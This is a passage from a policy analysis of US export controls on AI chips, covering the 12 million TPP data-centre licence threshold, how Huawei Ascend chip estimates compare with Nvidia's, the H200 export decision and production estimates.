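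This creates a conflict for multinational companies. A memo that rejects an Ascend server solely because of the BIS guidance would be good evidence of compliance in Washington, but might be used against the company in a Chinese court. Many buyers will also have commercial reasons to decline, such as immature software, and should record them if they are genuine. A company with staff and assets in China needs Chinese legal advice before it sends a refusal. The threat is much less serious for a company without them. Freshfields describes a general warning and names no company that China has acted against.

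The US rule on data centres prompted another warning on 17 November 2026, when China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers covered chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries.

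WilmerHale explains that the total is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in the group. It includes only the capacity that the covered companies can access, so capacity reserved for other customers should not count. Separate sites count together if they share work as a single system. Holland & Knight adds that the limit can also apply when a customer from another country uses the capacity to train models for a Chinese company.

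An operator that changes how it uses its chips may also need a licence, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that already provided this much access must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but the company must still report the arrangement to BIS.

Ascend chips can probably count towards the 12 million. The rule covers 3A090 items that are subject to the EAR, including foreign-made ones. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, and National Law Review notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains so when built into a foreign server. Since BIS thinks Chinese 3A090 chips are likely to be subject to the EAR, leaving them out would be inconsistent.

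This is an inference from the two sets of rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have had Ascend chips in mind. Its explanation of the rule refers to both "U.S. advanced" chips and computing power "based on U.S. technology". Given BIS's view of how Huawei makes Ascend chips, the second phrase fits them better than the first. The hardware examples in National Law Review are all from Nvidia and AMD.

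If Ascend chips count toward the limit, the number of 910Cs needed to exceed it depends heavily on the chip's disputed core count.

| Chip and estimate | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Ascend 910C, from Huawei's system total | 12,500 | 961 |
| Ascend 910C, with 24 cores in the package | 6,016 | 1,995 |
| Ascend 950, roadmap speed | 8,000 | 1,501 |
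| Ascend 950PR, as sold in the Atlas 350 | 6,240 | 1,924 |

For a data centre with only Ascend chips, GP10 may be a problem from the first chip, long before the total reaches 12 million. A data centre run by Huawei has another problem, because supplying covered chips to a Chinese company already required a licence wherever the company's site was.

The total matters more in a data centre with both American and Chinese chips. Suppose an operator in Malaysia gives Chinese customers access to 500 H100s and 384 Huawei 910Cs. The H100s contribute 7.9 million TPP. If each 910C has a TPP of 12,500, the total is 12.7 million, which exceeds the limit. If each has a TPP of 6,016, the total is 10.2 million, which is below it. The estimate for the Huawei chip could determine whether the operator needs a licence under this rule for its Nvidia chips. The operator should use the higher figure, since the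 910C has two compute dies.

Staying below 12 million does not guarantee compliance. BIS now says that an older control, from 2023, already applied if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power of a data centre's chips. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to disclose it voluntarily. National Law Review is openly sceptical of the claim, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable".

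WilmerHale also questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule behind the new limit. It notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. An operator might eventually win on this point in court, but it would be unwise to plan on that with the February deadline so close.

### Records

The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A buyer's file should identify the exact model and version, and list every performance figure with its date, number format and original source. It should also contain the calculation, the questions sent to the supplier and the replies, including refusals. If the buyer rejected a figure, the buyer should record why. For a test sample, the file should show its purpose, the test results and what happened to the chip afterwards.

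Data centres need records of their customers as well. Under the new rule, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An operator with Ascend chips should therefore be ready to show how much capacity each customer can use and the TPP it assigned to each chip.

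These files need updating when better evidence appears. An operator that used Huawei's later documents to assign the 910C a TPP of 6,016 had a reasonable basis at the time. After the 2025 teardowns found two dies in the package, that number would be hard to defend in a licence decision.

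## Estimates of Chinese chips in decisions about export policy

Officials who decide which American chips may be sold to China compare Chinese chips with the American chip under consideration, whereas foundries, buyers and data-centre operators compare them with a fixed legal limit. The officials do this because an American chip adds less to what Chinese companies can do if they can already buy something similar at home. In December 2025 this comparison helped officials decide whether Nvidia could sell its H200 in China. An analyst working from published specifications came to the opposite conclusion from theirs.

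### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that he had concluded the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from a complete ban to unlimited exports that would overwhelm Huawei in its home market.

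Officials compared whole systems rather than single chips. They found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips, according to a press report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China to the Commerce Secretary. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

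The public evidence for this account is thin. Bloomberg attributed it to one person familiar with the deliberations, and articles such as Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* repeat Bloomberg's report. The quoted sentence about the NVL72 gives no workload or number format, so it is unclear whether officials ran a test or only compared published peak speeds.

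Officials also had reasons that didn't depend on Huawei having caught up. They feared that a complete ban would help Huawei's chip business and saw the H200 as a compromise between a ban and selling Blackwell chips, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Aides wanted American buyers to keep a lead of about 18 months while Chinese developers stayed on US technology, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*.

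These arguments are hard to reconcile. If Huawei's systems are already as good as Nvidia's, the H200 adds little to China's capability but gives Chinese customers little reason to leave Huawei. An H200 good enough to win those customers probably gives them something they couldn't get at home. Both arguments could be true if customers mainly want Nvidia's software, but then the hardware comparison matters less than the reports suggest.

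### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth get case-by-case review, while faster ones still face a presumption of denial. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes no change to either limit.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
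|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT, from the roadmap | 8,000 | 4.0 |

BIS's other example is the MI325X, and the limits appear to have been set just above that chip. They don't correspond to any Huawei chip. The H200 has about 27 per cent more TPP and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, so a chip-by-chip comparison would not have shown Nvidia and Huawei to be level.

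The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. An independent laboratory tests them there, and the US government collects a 25 per cent fee as an import tax.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That argument doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the 910C's performance.

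### The Council on Foreign Relations analysis

After the announcement, McGuire compared the two companies' roadmaps for the Council on Foreign Relations and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. The best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and would have seventeen times as much by the second half of 2027.

McGuire then multiplied speed by the number of chips. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. In the high scenario, it makes twice as many each year. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

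McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The January rule made that scenario unrealistic. Under the 50 per cent cap, selling three million H200s to China would require six million for American customers. McGuire, writing before BIS published the cap, puts Nvidia's total 2025 output of AI chips at 4.5 million. The argument still applies to smaller sales, but they would give China a smaller boost.

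### How the measure changes the answer

The officials and McGuire could both have been right about the hardware. The table compares the CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 version of the NVL72. The CloudMatrix's 16-bit speed and the ratios for memory and power come from TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. The other rows use Nvidia's dense speeds for the NVL72, 180 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 720 PFLOPS in FP4.

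| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 1.7 times |
| Peak speed in the shortest floating-point format each supports | 0.4 times |
| Total memory | 3.6 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | More than 2 times |
| Power use | Nearly 4 times |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 0.3 times |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 0.4 times |

One could fairly call Huawei's system at least as good as Nvidia's on 16-bit speed or memory, but Nvidia's would be much better for running a model in FP4, which the 910C doesn't support.

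A good argument for comparing systems rather than individual chips is that training a large model takes thousands of chips anyway, so a customer may not care how fast each one is. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, points out that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips about half as fast as Nvidia's H100.

The CloudMatrix 384 should also count as one machine. According to Epoch AI, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, at about 400 gigabytes per second each. Each chip in the NVL72 gets 900. Huawei's newer 8,192-chip system can't do this because traffic between distant chips has to share links. Judging that system would require knowing its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other, but Huawei doesn't publish it.

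But comparing one system with another leaves out how many of each there are. Even in McGuire's high scenario, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones. A Chinese company with a CloudMatrix may be well equipped while the country as a whole remains short of computing power.

Power use matters less to customers in China, where electricity is plentiful, than to customers elsewhere. High power use is therefore a stronger reason to doubt Huawei's prospects abroad than to doubt the usefulness of its chips to Chinese AI companies.

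The choice of measure can determine whether a new chip looks better or worse than its predecessor. McGuire treats the Ascend 950 as a step backwards because its TPP is about 36 per cent lower than the 910C's. But the 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, more than two and a half times the 910C's 16-bit speed, so it is a large improvement for models that work well in FP4.

The comparison changes again when price is included. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the Ascend 910B was a third as fast as the H100 and cost a third as much. For the 950DT, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000, against about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. These ratios are useful to a buyer who can get either chip, but less useful for estimating national capacity,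 because Huawei can't make as many chips as its customers want.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI's report converts Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026 into H100 equivalents. Somala and Bye (2026) summarised the report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* on 24 September.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average speed per chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 |
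| Total, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's, a figure Epoch AI rounds to 25. Huawei's share is just under 4 per cent, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

Epoch AI uses Huawei's announced speeds, although it expects real performance to be lower. It uses dense FP8 speeds for all chips except the 910C, for which it uses the FP16 speed because that chip doesn't support FP8. Huawei offers the 950DT with two memory sizes, and Epoch AI assumes the smaller one because China's main memory maker, CXMT, probably can't yet mass-produce the taller stacks that the larger size needs. Epoch AI also publishes its model and inputs, so readers can change them.

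Most of these choices favour Huawei. Using FP8 also favours Huawei, because the B300's FP4 speed is about three times its FP8 speed. The B300's legal TPP is 54,000, but calculating it from FP8 gives only about 36,000.

Errors in Huawei's chip speeds would hardly change the conclusion. If the 950PRs all ran at the lower speed of the Atlas 350 card, Huawei's share would fall from 3.8 to about 3.5 per cent. If every Huawei chip were twice as fast as announced, Huawei's share would still be below 8 per cent.

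The source of the memory makes a much larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. If those were Huawei's only chips, Nvidia's lead would be nearly 200-fold. That comparison leaves out 750,000 950PRs, whose slower memory could also come from China. Including them reduces the lead to about 46-fold, which probably better reflects what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory.

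Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM have 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth, compared with about 0.5 per cent of its total computing speed. Extending the calculation to all 1.5 million Huawei chips raises the bandwidth figure to between 5 and 6 per cent, but Huawei is not close to Nvidia on any measure of total output.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Published speeds for the 910C differ by at most a factor of two, and teardowns have largely settled that dispute, but production estimates differ far more.

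| Source | Year of production | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, in June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000, for all of China |
| McGuire, median and high scenarios | 2025 | 400,000 and 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan | 2026 | 600,000, counting only 910Cs |
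| McGuire, median and high scenarios | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
| US officials, as reported in December 2025 | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs |

The official estimates are the lowest for 2025 and the highest for 2026. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" three months before the H200 decision.

Much of the disagreement about 2026 comes from memory supply. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would have enough logic dies for more than five million 910Cs that year, but enough Chinese HBM for at most 300,000. The officials' "few million" makes more sense as an estimate of Huawei's supply of logic dies than of finished chips, but this is a guess because nobody has published the calculation.

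Confusing dies with chips could have a similar effect. The reported Huawei plan included up to 1.6 million dies across all models, but each 910C needs two, so that would be enough for only 800,000 910C chips.

McGuire's account of the earlier estimates also has problems. It describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had already published an estimate of 805,000. It also says that SemiAnalysis, their firm, forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the September report gives a similar range for 2026. McGuire may have used a different SemiAnalysis report or mistaken the year. The error doesn't undermine the conclusion, because the high scenario is close to what analysts now think happened in 2025.

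Even if the officials' estimate is right, Huawei's three million 910Cs would be equivalent to only about 2.4 million H100s, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026. But that would be nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, and Chinese companies would need the H200 much less.

Later evidence suggests that the officials were too optimistic about Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026. In September Huawei's Eric Xu said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware. This shortage counts against the idea that Chinese companies already had all the computing power they wanted, though it doesn't show how many chips there are, since demand could exceed even a large supply.

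Satellite images offer a check that doesn't rely on estimates of Huawei's supply chain. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Converting megawatts into computing power still requires assuming which chips are inside, and one site isn't enough to establish national output.

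### What became of the H200s

Beijing kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. By May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none under its licences, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing told them to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first limited deliveries in August.

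Several large Chinese internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200 chips each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which cites Reuters. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

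The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about 68 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. This supports McGuire's view that even moderate exports would be large by Chinese standards.

Beijing's behaviour is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in China, said within days of the announcement that China was rejecting the chips. Chinese companies had ordered H200s, which suggests that Beijing was protecting Huawei from a product its customers wanted. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Huawei's chips were good enough.

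McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That now looks less convincing, because Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved a much better chip. Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwell, but a long-term plan to build up Chinese suppliers explains more of its behavior.

The argument about software has some support. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD, which is the kind of shift that supporters of the sales worried about. The H200 policy had little chance to prevent it, though, because DeepSeek released V4 before any H200s arrived.

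### Who benefits from a high or low estimate

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate, or quotes one, has a stake in the policy.

| Party | Use for a high estimate of Huawei | Use for a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Wins customers and official support | May make tighter controls seem less urgent |
| Nvidia | Supports the case for selling in China | Reassures customers elsewhere |
| Supporters of controls | Justifies stricter limits on memory and equipment | Shows that the controls work |
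| Opponents of controls | Shows that the controls have failed | Makes Huawei look easy to displace |

Each side can use high or low estimates, so knowing who produced a number isn't enough to tell whether it is too high or too low. Patel and colleagues, for example, favour strict controls on HBM, and their forecast of five million 910Cs if there were no memory shortage is among the highest published. They use it to show what the controls are preventing.

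Nvidia has the most direct interest. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time of the H200 decision, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and that US export policy has "already largely backfired". The argument could be right, but Nvidia would earn billions of dollars a year if officials accepted it.

Huawei has good reason to promote its systems. In The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, the company says its networking can make up for weaker chips. Xu's admission about capacity deserves more weight than that claim, because it's an unhelpful thing to tell a foreign customer. (It may have been a useful thing to tell a Chinese customer who was slow to order.)

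### Better evidence

The January rule describes the kind of test that would help with Chinese chips. It requires a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to confirm an H200's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips before it leaves for China. Few people doubt those figures, but no comparable test of the 910C is public, even though the case for exporting the H200 rested partly on the 910C's performance.

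BIS could commission the same measurements on Ascend chips. It would need only a few samples and could publish the results without revealing where it got them. The government may already have done this in secret, in which case a short public summary would be enough. Testing a whole CloudMatrix is harder because someone has to buy or rent 384 connected chips. The test should use named models, state the number format and measure the power consumed, since the choice of model, the number format and whether power is counted can each change which system performs better.

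Clearer definitions would improve production estimates most. An official estimate should give a range and specify the year, whether it counts dies or finished chips, and how much foreign memory it assumes. "Between 300,000 and five million, depending on memory" would have been more useful to Congress than "a few million", and would have directed attention to the supply of HBM.

Teardown results could narrow that range. If laboratories and governments shared the manufacturing date, die maker and memory maker of every Ascend chip they opened, they could see whether Huawei was still using its stockpile of foreign parts or had moved to Chinese ones.

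Serial numbers might even give a production total. Allied statisticians in the Second World War used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. If the numbers run in sequence from 1, the standard formula is:

Estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ number of samples) − 1

If the highest serial number among 20 randomly chosen chips were 760,000, the estimate would be about 798,000. The method would fail if Huawei didn't number its chips in order, or if the samples all came from one early batch. Checking for a sequence would take little work once the chips were in a laboratory.
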